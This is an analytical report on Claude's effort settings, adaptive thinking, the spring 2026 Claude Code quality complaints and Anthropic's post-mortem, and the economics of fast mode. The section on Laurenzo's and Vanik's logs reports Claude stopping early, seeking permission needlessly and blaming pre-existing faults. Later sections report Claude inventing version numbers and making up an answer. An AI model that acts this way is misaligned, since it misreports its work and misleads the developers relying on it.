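Anthropic measured the effect of effort more directly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Anthropic gave these results:

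| Effort | Tasks passed | Output tokens compared with max |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55.1% | 40% fewer |
| Medium | 61.1% | 23% fewer |
| Max | 65.4% | |

Going from low to medium effort added 6 percentage points and used 28% more output tokens, and going from medium to max added another 4.3 points and used 30% more tokens. If Artificial Analysis's tests followed the same proportions, Opus 4.6 would have used about 45 million output tokens at medium effort and 35 million at low, still more than Opus 4.5. This is a rough estimate because the tests are different, but it suggests that the max setting doesn't explain the whole increase.

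More effort didn't always help. On MCP-Atlas, which tests work that requires several outside tools, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort but 59.5% at max, below Opus 4.5's 62.3%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, its scores were very similar at every effort level because, on all but the easier puzzles, it used up all the available thinking tokens even at low effort.

Opus 4.6 sometimes did better without extended thinking. Anthropic turned thinking off for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, because the model scored higher that way. Effort was still set to max, which shows that thinking and effort are separate settings. In Artificial Analysis's own version of the terminal test, Opus 4.6 scored 49% without thinking and 46% with adaptive thinking at max effort. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain this small difference, but longer thinking may have left less time for trying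 commands.

#### Was adaptive thinking better than a budget?

Anthropic's own results for Opus 4.6 don't clearly support the claim in AWS's guide that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget. In its tests on long inputs, Anthropic ran the model both with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens and with adaptive thinking at max effort.

| Test | 64,000-token budget | Adaptive, max effort |
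|---|---|---|
| Retrieving eight hidden items, 256K version | 91.9 | 93.0 |
| Retrieving eight hidden items, 1M version | 78.3 | 76.0 |
| Searching a network step by step, 256K version | 61.5 | 61.1 |
| Searching a network step by step, 1M version | 41.2 | 38.7 |
| Finding direct links in a network, 256K version | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Finding direct links in a network, 1M version | 71.1 | 72.0 |

Each approach did better on three of the six tests, and the budget had a slightly higher average. The tests don't involve coding. Anthropic doesn't list how many tokens each setting used, so adaptive thinking may have used either less or more thinking to get similar scores.

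### Results from newer models

Extra effort helps a lot on some hard coding tasks. Martin reports that on the 50 hardest tasks in FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort, for $5.35 per task, and 30.9% at max effort, for $19.00 per task. The score was 2.7 times as high, and the cost was about 3.5 times as high. The higher cost may be worthwhile for a user who needs those tasks done, since the low-effort run fails on most of the tasks that the max-effort run can do.

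On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Fable 5.1 scored about 53% at low effort for $0.30 per question and 61% at max effort for $2.23. The final step to max raised the cost by 46% but added only half a percentage point, which is within the normal variation between runs.

Some work needs little thinking even from a strong model. When Martin used an automatic tool to cut the cost of running Opus 5.5 on legal questions, the tool chose low effort. Thinking tokens fell by about 84%, while accuracy changed by less than a point. Total cost fell by about 67%, partly because of caching and a cheaper processing option.

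Fable 5.2 follows the same general pattern. Anthropic recommends starting at high effort because most of the model's ability is available at that level, and gains above it are uneven. It recommends max effort for the rare task where time and cost don't matter, or for finding out the best the model can do.

According to Martin, these differences arise because deliberation helps only while there is still evidence to find. At low effort, an agent may answer from the first search result when the third would have corrected it. At high effort, it may keep deliberating after it has everything it needs, which wastes tokens and can make the answer worse. A developer can tell which problem is more common only by running the same tasks at several effort levels.

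### How the controls changed after February

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, adaptive thinking was an alternative to the thinking budget. By September, it was the only mode on the newest Opus model. This table shows how each model responds to requests through the API.

| Model | Request with a thinking budget | Request with no thinking setting | Can thinking be turned off? | Default effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
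| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Uses the budget | No thinking | Yes | High |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Uses the budget, but deprecated | No thinking | Yes | High |
| Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (April and May) | Error | No thinking | Yes | High |
| Opus 5 (July) | Error | Adaptive thinking | Only at high effort or below | High |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | Error | Adaptive thinking | No | Medium |

"Deprecated" means the old setting still works but Anthropic plans to remove it. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* told developers to switch to adaptive thinking and effort levels for Opus 4.7 and later. A program that still sends a budget to one of those models gets an error. Martin reproduced this mistake while moving a customer-support program from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. The API rejected every request to sort customers' messages because of one outdated thinking setting.

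Other changes produce no error, so developers can easily miss them. If a program doesn't specify a thinking setting, Opus 4.8 doesn't think, but Opus 5 does, and the developer pays for it. The thinking also counts toward max_tokens, so a cap that was large enough before may now cut off answers. After a switch to Opus 5.5, a program that doesn't specify an effort level runs at medium instead of high.

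These defaults apply to the API. Claude Code has its own default effort level. Anthropic changed it in March 2026, and users complained about the change.

Developers can't turn off thinking in Opus 5.5, so they can no longer test whether a task goes better without it, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. They can only lower the effort level, and Claude may then skip thinking on simple requests. Anthropic's cheaper current models give developers more choice. Haiku 5.5 can run without thinking at high effort or below. Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that turns off thinking at the start of a response but still lets the model write short progress notes between actions.

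### Why "high" doesn't mean the same thing on every model

Each model learns in training how to respond to an effort level, so the same level can have a different effect in a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which introduced the setting with Opus 4.5, explains that token use depends on the problem's difficulty and the model's estimate of how many tokens it will need. Two models can make different estimates for the same prompt and effort level.

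Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 follows effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium, where it does only what the user asked for, and that Sonnet 5 at medium effort is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. The levels changed again in Sonnet 5.5, so Anthropic advises developers to retest them instead of copying their old settings.

A newer model may also match an older one at a lower effort level. On CursorBench 3.2, another coding benchmark, Martin found that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from cheaper cache reads, but Fable 5.1 would still have cost about 40% less at Fable 5's prices.

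Anthropic's recommended level for coding has also fallen. It suggested starting at xhigh with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and at high with Opus 5, and it made medium the default on Opus 5.5. Anthropic hasn't published token counts for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, so it's unclear whether Opus 5.5 thinks less by default than Opus 5 did.

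## Did less thinking make Claude Code worse in early 2026?

Less thinking was partly responsible. From February to April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic blamed three changes to the product in a post-mortem published on 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One made Claude think less by default, one deleted reasoning it had already done, and one limited how much it wrote. Adaptive thinking probably contributed too, at least in some sessions, but the post-mortem doesn't mention it.

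| Date | What Anthropic changed | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Made adaptive thinking the default in Claude Code | Users of Opus 4.6 |
| 4 March | Lowered the default effort level from high to medium | Users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| 26 March | Introduced a bug that deleted earlier reasoning | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| 7 April | Returned the default to high | API, cloud, Team and Enterprise users |
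| 10 April | Fixed the bug | |
| 16 April | Told Claude to keep its text short | Users of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| 20 April | Removed that instruction | |
| 22 April | Returned the default to high | Pro and Max subscribers on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

Individual subscribers returned to high effort later than 7 April, the date the post-mortem gives for Anthropic's reversal of the effort change. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists the return to high effort for Pro and Max as new that week, and claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates the update to 22 April. Max subscribers who stayed on Opus 4.6 and never changed the setting therefore spent seven weeks at medium effort.

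### What Laurenzo's analysis found

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD. According to VentureBeat (2026), she posted a report to Claude Code's public issue page on 2 April, saying Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Her evidence covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of thinking and 234,760 tool calls.

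The programmer Ben Vanik posted a full analysis with the same figures. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026) names him as Laurenzo's collaborator. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), Vanik explains that Claude wrote the analysis from his logs. He did demanding work on graphics-processor drivers and other systems software, with agents that ran for half an hour or more at a time and had to follow over 5,000 words of project rules.

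Measuring the thinking was difficult because Claude Code had stopped storing its text. Vanik's logs contained the text of every thinking block up to 4 March, but none by 12 March. Each block still had a signature, a string of characters that accompanies the thinking, so the analysis used the signature's length to estimate how much Claude had thought when the text was missing. In 7,146 blocks that had both, the correlation between signature length and text length was 0.971.

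By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters between 30 January and 8 February to 720 in late February. It was about 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March.

Claude's behavior changed over the same weeks:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
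| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the early period, before editing a file, Claude typically read it and related files, searched for other code that used the same function, and checked the tests. Later it often read only the file itself. As a result, it sometimes inserted new code between a function and the comment describing it.

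Claude also began stopping early. Vanik wrote a hook that looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?" in Claude's final message and made it continue. The hook fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March. In 73 of those cases, Claude said that a fault existed before its own changes. In another 40 it asked for permission to continue, and in 18 it simply tried to stop.

### Problems with the comparison

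The numbers describe a real change in how Vanik's sessions went, but several things besides thinking changed at the same time.

The early period mixes two models, since sessions before 5 February must have used one older than Opus 4.6. The number of files Claude read per edit fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the week of 2 February, before adaptive thinking became the default. Opus 4.6 may read less before editing than the older model did.

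The early period also has a much smaller sample. Its 72 edits to files not recently read were 6.2% of its total, which implies about 1,160 edits in two weeks, compared with nearly 15,000 for 8 to 23 March by the same calculation. A couple of unusual tasks could have shifted the early figures a lot.

Many of the edits to files "not recently read" were probably to files that Claude had read much earlier in the session. Until 1 April, Claude Code's editing tool worked only on files that Claude had opened with the reading tool, and viewing a file with a shell command wasn't enough, according to Anthropic's changelog. Max subscribers also got the 1M-token context window by default on 13 March, which keeps old files in context for longer, so Claude has less need to reread them.

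The hook's record is weaker evidence than it looks. The analysis contrasts 173 firings with none before 8 March, but it also says Vanik wrote the hook because of the bad behavior and added each phrase after an incident, so the hook could not have fired earlier. The categories add up to 149 firings and the daily counts to 176, not 173. Some of the phrases it caught may also have been true. One programmer on the forum Hacker News said Claude had correctly identified older faults in his projects.

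#### More agents at once

In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March, he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. He wrote about the same number of prompts in both months, so each agent probably got less guidance. This might explain part of the rise in interruptions and the drop in prompts per session from 35.9 to 27.9.

It can't explain the earlier decline. Claude was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, when by his account he was still running only a few sessions.

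According to the analysis, poor work also multiplied the cost of the sessions. It reports 80 times as many API requests in March as in February, with wasted work accounting for a factor of about 10 to 15. But its February figures include 5,608 prompts and only 1,498 requests, although a prompt normally takes at least one request. Much of the February data is probably missing, so the cost comparison is unreliable.

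### Cherny's first reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, answered on the issue page and copied his reply to Hacker News. He thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion, that the decline was linked to the thinking text disappearing.

Cherny said that hiding the text changed only the display, and that Claude still thought with the same budgets. Responses were faster because Anthropic could skip summarizing the thinking, and users could restore the summaries with the showThinkingSummaries setting. While the text was hidden, Claude Code didn't save it in the user's local files, so a Claude model reading those files might wrongly conclude that no thinking had taken place.

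He then named two changes that could have reduced thinking. The first was adaptive thinking, on by default since 9 February, which he said tended to work better than fixed budgets "across the board". The second was medium effort, which he said began on 3 March and was the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users. Anthropic announced it in a dialog that let users opt out, and showed the effort level the first few times they opened Claude Code afterwards.

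Users who wanted more thinking could choose high or max effort, or type "ultrathink" to get high effort for one turn. They could also turn adaptive thinking off. Cherny added that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for Team and Enterprise customers, and the company made that change on 7 April.

Cherny's point about the display is sound, and it weakens the claim that quality fell because the thinking text disappeared. But it doesn't explain the February decline, because the logs still had all the thinking text until 4 March, and its estimated length had already fallen by two-thirds by then. Medium effort also came too late to cause that fall, so adaptive thinking is the only one of the two settings he named whose timing fits.

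Even so, the median thinking block can get shorter without Claude thinking less overall, because adaptive thinking lets Claude split the same reasoning into more pieces between actions. The median can also miss a reduction, because a turn on which Claude skips thinking leaves no block to measure. This might be why the estimate hardly moved when Anthropic lowered the default effort. Total thinking per task would be a better measure, but the analysis doesn't include it.

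### Turns with no reasoning

Within hours, Cherny was reading users' conversations himself. He had asked for them after some users on Hacker News said that Claude still rushed its work at high effort. One user posted the identifiers of several sessions, and Cherny read five of them.

Every request in those sessions had used high effort, so the new default wasn't responsible. Claude had invented a version number for the payment company Stripe's API, part of the identifier for a saved version of a project, and a list of software packages, all on turns where it had produced no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny wrote that the data pointed to adaptive thinking "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns" and that his team was investigating with the people who work on the model.

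This is the most direct evidence that too little thinking caused errors. It compares turns within the same sessions, with the same model, user and effort level. It comes from Anthropic's own records, which show whether Claude reasoned even when the user can't see the reasoning. It also fits the design of adaptive thinking, because Claude has to judge whether a question needs thought before thinking about it, and a version number looks like something it can recall.

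But five conversations are a small sample, and the user had picked them because they went badly. Cherny didn't say how many turns without reasoning were correct. Many may have been, since Claude often skips thinking for simple steps like running a test. The user also sent the conversations while the bug of 26 March was still active, so missing earlier reasoning could have contributed to some of the errors.

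As a temporary fix, Cherny suggested a setting that turns off adaptive thinking and gives Claude a fixed thinking budget on every turn. One user said it made a huge difference. The user who had supplied the five conversations also tried it, but soon reported three more bad sessions, including one in which Claude made up an answer without researching it. Adaptive thinking wasn't the whole problem in his case.

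Another user asked why the issue was still closed if Anthropic had found a fault. Someone else pointed out that Cherny had received new data in the roughly five hours between the two replies. Still, anyone who read just the issue page would have seen only the first explanation.

### What the post-mortem found

The post-mortem says that the API wasn't affected and that Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models. The three causes began on different dates and affected different users, so the decline looked broad and inconsistent.

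#### Medium effort

After the February launch, some users told Anthropic that Opus 4.6 at high effort occasionally thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. It also helped users stay within the usage limits of their subscriptions.

The tests had therefore detected the loss, and Anthropic accepted it, a decision the company called "the wrong tradeoff" in its post-mortem. An average over many tasks can hide a large loss on the hardest tasks, which people like Vanik were mainly using Claude Code for.

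Anthropic tried to draw attention to the setting with startup notices, an on-screen selector and the return of the "ultrathink" keyword, but most users stayed at medium. The post-mortem gives no reason, though several are likely. Medium may have been good enough for routine work, and people rarely change defaults. Some users missed the announcement. One programmer on Hacker News lost about a day because he learned of the change only after the quality of Claude's work collapsed. As of mid-April, Pro subscribers couldn't change the level at all in Anthropic's desktop app or its Cowork product, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*.

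So the fact that most users kept the default is poor evidence that they preferred it. Anthropic changed the default back after users said they would rather start at high effort and lower it for simple tasks.

#### Deleted reasoning

A conversation leaves the cache after an hour without activity, so the next request costs more. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce that cost by removing Claude's old thinking from the conversation once, when the user returned.

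Claude Code was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when the user returned after a break. Because of a bug, it deleted earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Suppose Claude decides to leave a function alone because another program depends on it, and the user then goes to lunch. After the intended deletion, Claude might have to work out the reason again. With the bug, it would lose that reason again a turn or two later, and could then edit the function. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of an action, even the reasoning behind that action disappeared.

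Users saw this as forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tools. The deletions also made the cached conversation unusable. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Two other changes had similar effects. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had shortened the cache time for some requests on 6 March, and that on 26 March it began counting usage faster during busy hours for Free, Pro and Max users.

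The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and normal tests never sit idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even testing the public version didn't reveal it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

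That second experiment also suggests that the bug spared many users who worked in a terminal. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it affected.

When Anthropic later had Claude review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to the other code it needed, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

#### A limit on words

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing text that the harness gives the model. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail.

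Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

This instruction limited Claude's visible text, not its thinking. But the notes Claude writes between actions may help it keep track of a task, so shortening them could have had a similar effect. The instruction was in place for only four days, two weeks after Laurenzo filed her report, so it can't explain the earlier complaints.

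#### What Anthropic said it would change

Anthropic began receiving reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its staff often used a different build of Claude Code than customers did. The company promised to have more staff use the public build, test every system prompt change on each model, and more gradually release changes that might affect quality. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits.

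Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the post-mortem was constructive but came about seven weeks after the first change. Some users told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's earlier responses had left them feeling "gaslit". InfoQ (2026) quotes a critic who thought it was deceptive to change the system prompt without notice after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one.

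### Did independent tests detect a decline?

The most widely shared benchmark result was wrong. On 12 April, BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6's score on its test of how often models make things up had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and that the model had been "nerfed". The software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and a single answer accounted for most of the drop.

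MarginLab's tracker was better designed. It runs 50 programming tasks a day in Claude Code itself, so it can detect changes in the harness as well as the model. In early April, it reported no significant decline.

That result rules out a collapse on ordinary tasks, but the tracker can't detect small changes quickly. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the pass rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points in a day's 50 tasks to count as significant, or by 4.8 points over 350 tasks and 2.3 over 1,400. In Anthropic's launch tests on Terminal-Bench, medium effort scored 4.3 points below max. The gap between medium and high is probably smaller, so the tracker would have needed several weeks to confirm it. Over the four days that the word limit was in place, a change would have needed to be roughly 7 points to count as significant.

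The test was also unlikely to catch the bug of 26 March unless its tasks sat idle for an hour. Results from separate programming problems reveal little about long sessions with thousands of words of project rules, where Vanik had the most trouble.

### How much does the post-mortem explain?

Willison (2026) concluded from the post-mortem that users had been complaining about real problems and that the models themselves had not caused them. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on whether the three causes account for all the problems, and the dates suggest they don't.

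Laurenzo's title was a complaint about the February updates. The steepest declines in the logs were also in February, when none of Anthropic's three causes existed. Adaptive thinking and Opus 4.6 were both new then, and Vanik's logs can't separate their effects. If Opus 4.6 sometimes skipped thinking when a task needed it, that is a weakness in how the model decides when to think, whichever setting exposed it.

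Medium effort can't explain every later complaint either. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code was sloppy and ignored instructions for two weeks even though he had set it to max effort. The bug may have affected his sessions, or adaptive thinking may have skipped reasoning in them.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. In Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company denied changing the effort level because of limited capacity or to free up computers for Mythos, its next model. The logs show little evidence of rationing at busy times. After 7 March, Claude's estimated thinking was about 21% longer during US West Coast working hours than in the evening and at night. The analysis still suggests rationing because the hourly figures varied more than before, but the highest came from an hour with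 only 13 blocks. Axios also mentions habituation, in which people notice more faults as a product loses its novelty. Habituation may have added to the complaints, but it can't explain why the model read fewer files.

A direct test would be to run the same long coding tasks on Opus 4.6 many times, with adaptive thinking on and off, and count the errors on turns without reasoning. The two modes performed about the same in Anthropic's published comparison, but it used searches through long texts, where the model has fewer occasions to guess a version number. The post-mortem doesn't include the findings of Cherny's investigation with the model team.

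Users who moved to Opus 4.7 on 16 April couldn't use Cherny's workaround because the new model has no fixed thinking budget (*Claude Code Digest*, 2026). Claude Code ran the model at xhigh effort by default.

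## What does fast mode speed up, and what does it cost?

Fast mode runs the same model but produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. Users' complaints that Opus 4.6 was slow were one reason Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level in March. Fast mode addresses the same complaints without reducing how much Claude thinks. Anthropic charged six times the standard price for fast mode at launch and now charges twice the standard price.

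### Which part of the wait gets shorter

A model first processes the prompt, handling many tokens at once, and then writes its output one token at a time. Fast mode speeds up the writing. Anthropic says the benefit is in output tokens per second, not the time to the first token.

The first stage can take several seconds. For Opus 5 at standard speed, the research group Epoch AI measured a wait of about 1.6 seconds plus 21.8 seconds per million input tokens, or roughly 5 seconds for 150,000 tokens. Almost none of the text in its prompts was cached. In a coding session, most of the prompt usually comes from the cache, so the wait should be shorter.

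The time fast mode saves therefore depends heavily on the length of the reply. This table assumes a 5-second wait for the first token, then output at 60 tokens per second normally and 150 in fast mode.

| Output tokens | Standard | Fast mode | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 seconds | 5.7 seconds | 1.2 times |
| 1,000 | 21.7 seconds | 11.7 seconds | 1.9 times |
| 10,000 | 171.7 seconds | 71.7 seconds | 2.4 times |

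Fast mode also speeds up thinking, since thinking counts as output. If Claude would normally think for a minute before replying, the reply starts sooner, even though the first thinking token arrives no earlier.

### How a provider can sell speed

Anthropic hasn't said how fast mode works. Providers have at least three ways to get faster output for more money.

The first is to serve fewer users at once. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. Providers batch many users' requests so that one reading serves them all. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* lists the number of requests per chip among the decisions that determine what it costs to serve a model. A larger batch makes each token cheaper, but each step takes longer.

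Suppose that a step takes 6 milliseconds to read the weights, plus 0.18 milliseconds for each request in the batch.

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16.8 ms | 60 | 3,571 |
| 4 | 6.7 ms | 149 | 595 |

Each user in the small batch gets output 2.5 times as fast. The hardware produces a sixth as many tokens in total, so each token costs six times as much.

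These invented numbers reproduce Anthropic's launch price, which was six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed. In *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, Goedecke is fairly confident that small batches explain the speedup, partly because that price is about what he would expect from them. But the price is weak evidence, because if the same step took 4.2 milliseconds plus 0.21 per request, a batch of 12 would give the same speedup at only twice the cost. Anthropic has charged that ratio on new models since May.

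Another method is speculative decoding. A small model drafts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. The large model discards the draft from the first rejected token onward, so longer drafts waste more computation. One of Goedecke's readers suggested that Anthropic was simply using this method more aggressively. Goedecke thinks that is possible, but points out that the big labs probably use it already and that longer drafts are less reliable.

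A provider can also use different hardware. Cerebras makes chips of about 70 square inches, compared with just over one square inch for Nvidia's H100. A chip that big has room for 44 GB of very fast memory, so it spends less time fetching weights from elsewhere. OpenAI used Cerebras chips for the fast coding model it released in the same month.

### The launch prices

The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* gives the full price list for Opus 4.6 in February, per million tokens:

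| | Standard | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| Input, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | $5 | $30 |
| Output, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | $25 | $150 |
| Input, longer prompts | $10 | $60 |
| Output, longer prompts | $37.50 | $225 |

A 50% discount ran until 16 February, so early users paid three times the standard price. On 13 March, Anthropic dropped the surcharge for long prompts at standard speed. By June, it charged $30 and $150 for fast mode on Opus 4.6, regardless of prompt length.

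GitHub gives Copilot subscribers a quota of premium requests. After the promotional period, it counted each request to the fast version of Opus 4.6 as 30 premium requests.

### What does it cost to save an hour?

At an assumed 60 tokens per second, Opus 4.6 takes 167 seconds to write 10,000 tokens. In fast mode, at 150 tokens per second, it takes 67. This saves 100 seconds but raises the price of the output from $0.25 to $1.50. The extra $1.25 is equivalent to $45 per hour saved, which an employer might be willing to pay if a programmer is waiting for the output.

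That figure excludes input. Anthropic doesn't promise that Claude reads input faster in fast mode, but fast mode multiplies the price of all input. According to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, reading from the cache cost $3 per million tokens in fast mode, compared with $0.50 at standard speed. Suppose an agent writes its 10,000 tokens over 20 steps of 500 tokens each, and rereads a cached conversation of 100,000 tokens at every step. It reads 2 million tokens, for $6 instead of $1. Including the extra charge for output, saving the same 100 seconds now costs an extra $6.25, or $225 per hour saved.

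Real use can involve even more input relative to output. OpenRouter's *Anthropic* (2026), a page from a service that resells access to many companies' models, shows the fast version of Opus 4.6 handling 562 million input tokens and 4.5 million output tokens in a day, or 125 input tokens for every output token. At the same assumed speeds, fast mode would have saved its users 12.5 hours in total. Each hour saved would have cost about $157 extra if all the input came from the cache, and about $1,170 if none did. The actual figure is presumably between these two, both of which are well above $45.

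#### Turning it on halfway through

Fast mode and standard speed use separate caches, so when a user turns on fast mode mid-conversation, Anthropic charges the full uncached input price for the whole conversation so far. With 150,000 tokens of context, that costs $4.50 at launch prices, compared with 7.5 cents to read the same tokens from the standard cache. The $4.50 equals the fast mode surcharge on 36,000 output tokens.

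The first fast reply may also be slow to start, because Claude has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic recommends turning on fast mode at the start of a session.

Switching back and forth costs more. In June, Anthropic told users that they would pay this charge only once per conversation, but its current documentation says that each later switch makes Claude reread part or all of the conversation uncached. The current account makes more sense, because the cache for one speed doesn't contain what Claude read and wrote at the other.

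### Why a task speeds up by less than 2.5 times

A coding agent spends part of its time running tests, compiling programs and searching files, and fast mode doesn't speed up any of that. If w is the share of a turn spent on such work, and the rest goes on writing output, the speedup is

1 / (w + (1 − w) / 2.5)

| Share of the turn spent on tools | A 10-minute turn becomes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
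| None | 4 minutes | 2.5 times |
| 25% | 5.5 minutes | 1.82 times |
| 50% | 7 minutes | 1.43 times |
| 75% | 8.5 minutes | 1.18 times |
| 90% | 9.4 minutes | 1.06 times |

The price per token is the same in every row. A programmer whose test suite takes most of the turn would probably gain more from speeding up the tests than from using fast mode, and wouldn't pay a higher price per token.

### Fast mode or lower effort?

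Lower effort also gives quicker answers, but it reduces their quality. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench tests of Opus 4.6, going from max to low effort cut output by 40% and the score by about 10 points. Fast mode at max effort would cut the time spent generating output by up to 60% and should not change the score, but each token would cost six times as much, whereas lower effort reduces the bill.

Lower effort also tends to reduce tool calls, and so the time spent waiting for them. Anthropic suggests combining fast mode with lower effort on straightforward tasks, where quality is likely to drop only slightly.

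Anthropic advises using fast mode for live debugging and standard speed for long autonomous runs, where the extra speed is rarely worth the price. Finishing an overnight job at 3 a.m. instead of 5 a.m. doesn't help if nobody will look at the result until morning. At fast mode's launch price, Carlini's compiler would have cost about $120,000 instead of $20,000.

Long jobs with deadlines are the exception, because Anthropic lists time-sensitive work among the good uses of fast mode. So its advice depends more on whether someone is waiting for the result than on how long the task runs.

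### Has anyone checked the speed and the quality?

No one seems to have published an independent test of fast mode's speed or quality. The 2.5 figure comes from Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, noted on launch day that it wasn't in the documentation. He found it in a Twitter post.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reports that the standard version runs at 41.9 tokens per second on Anthropic's own API, and between 42.0 and 44.7 on Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's services. Newer models are somewhat faster, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 52.8 for Opus 5. If Opus 4.6's standard speed is 41.9, fast mode would reach at most 105 tokens per second. Goedecke's estimate of about 170 is an inference from a standard speed of 65, and he timed neither speed.

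Fast mode is a better deal when the starting speed is slower, because the same multiple saves more seconds. At 41.9 tokens per second, the 10,000-token example saves 143 seconds, and the cost per hour saved falls from $45 to $31. But 2.5 times is the maximum speedup. If it were only 2 times at a busy moment, the cost per hour saved would rise from $45 to $54.

Anthropic also says that fast mode doesn't change the model's intelligence or capabilities. This is plausible, since neither smaller batches nor a careful form of speculative decoding needs a different model, but it is still only the company's claim. A customer could test it by running the same tasks at each speed, using the API's report of which speed it used for each response. Ruling out a difference of a few points in score would take many runs.

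### How do OpenAI's fast options compare?

OpenAI first responded with a different model. On 12 February, Willison (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the model generates 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. He expected it to be very useful for hands-on coding, because such quick replies let programmers stay absorbed in their work.

Goedecke tried the model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, and didn't like it. It was about 15 times as fast as the full GPT-5.3-Codex but got confused and made errors in tool calls that the full model would never make. He argues that users spend most of their time dealing with an agent's mistakes, so six times the speed with 20% more mistakes would be a bad tradeoff. Those numbers are hypothetical, but the argument is good for long tasks, where later steps build on an early error. It applies less to small edits that the programmer reads immediately.

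OpenAI later added a mode closer to Anthropic's. It runs the same model faster but uses more credits. The table's Codex figures come from OpenAI's *Speed*.

| Option | Same model? | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, Opus 4.6 | Yes | Up to 2.5 times | 6 times |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | No | About 15 times | Separate usage limits |
| Codex fast mode, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 1.5 times | 2 times |
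| Codex fast mode, GPT-5.5 | Yes | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Fast mode, Opus 4.8 and later | Yes | Up to 2.5 times | 2 times |

On these figures, Anthropic now offers a bigger speedup than OpenAI for the same or a smaller markup. But OpenAI's numbers are from before its GPT-6 models, and each company reported its own figures.

### How the price fell and the older models lost fast mode

The biggest change came on 28 May, when Anthropic (2026) launched fast mode for Opus 4.8 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That is twice the standard rate, while fast mode for the older models stayed at six times the standard rate. Anthropic gave no reason. It may have found a cheaper method, or set the February price high to limit demand when it had little spare capacity.

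The dates in this table come mostly from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Prices are per million input and output tokens. The last column repeats the 10,000-token example at 60 tokens per second, counting output only.

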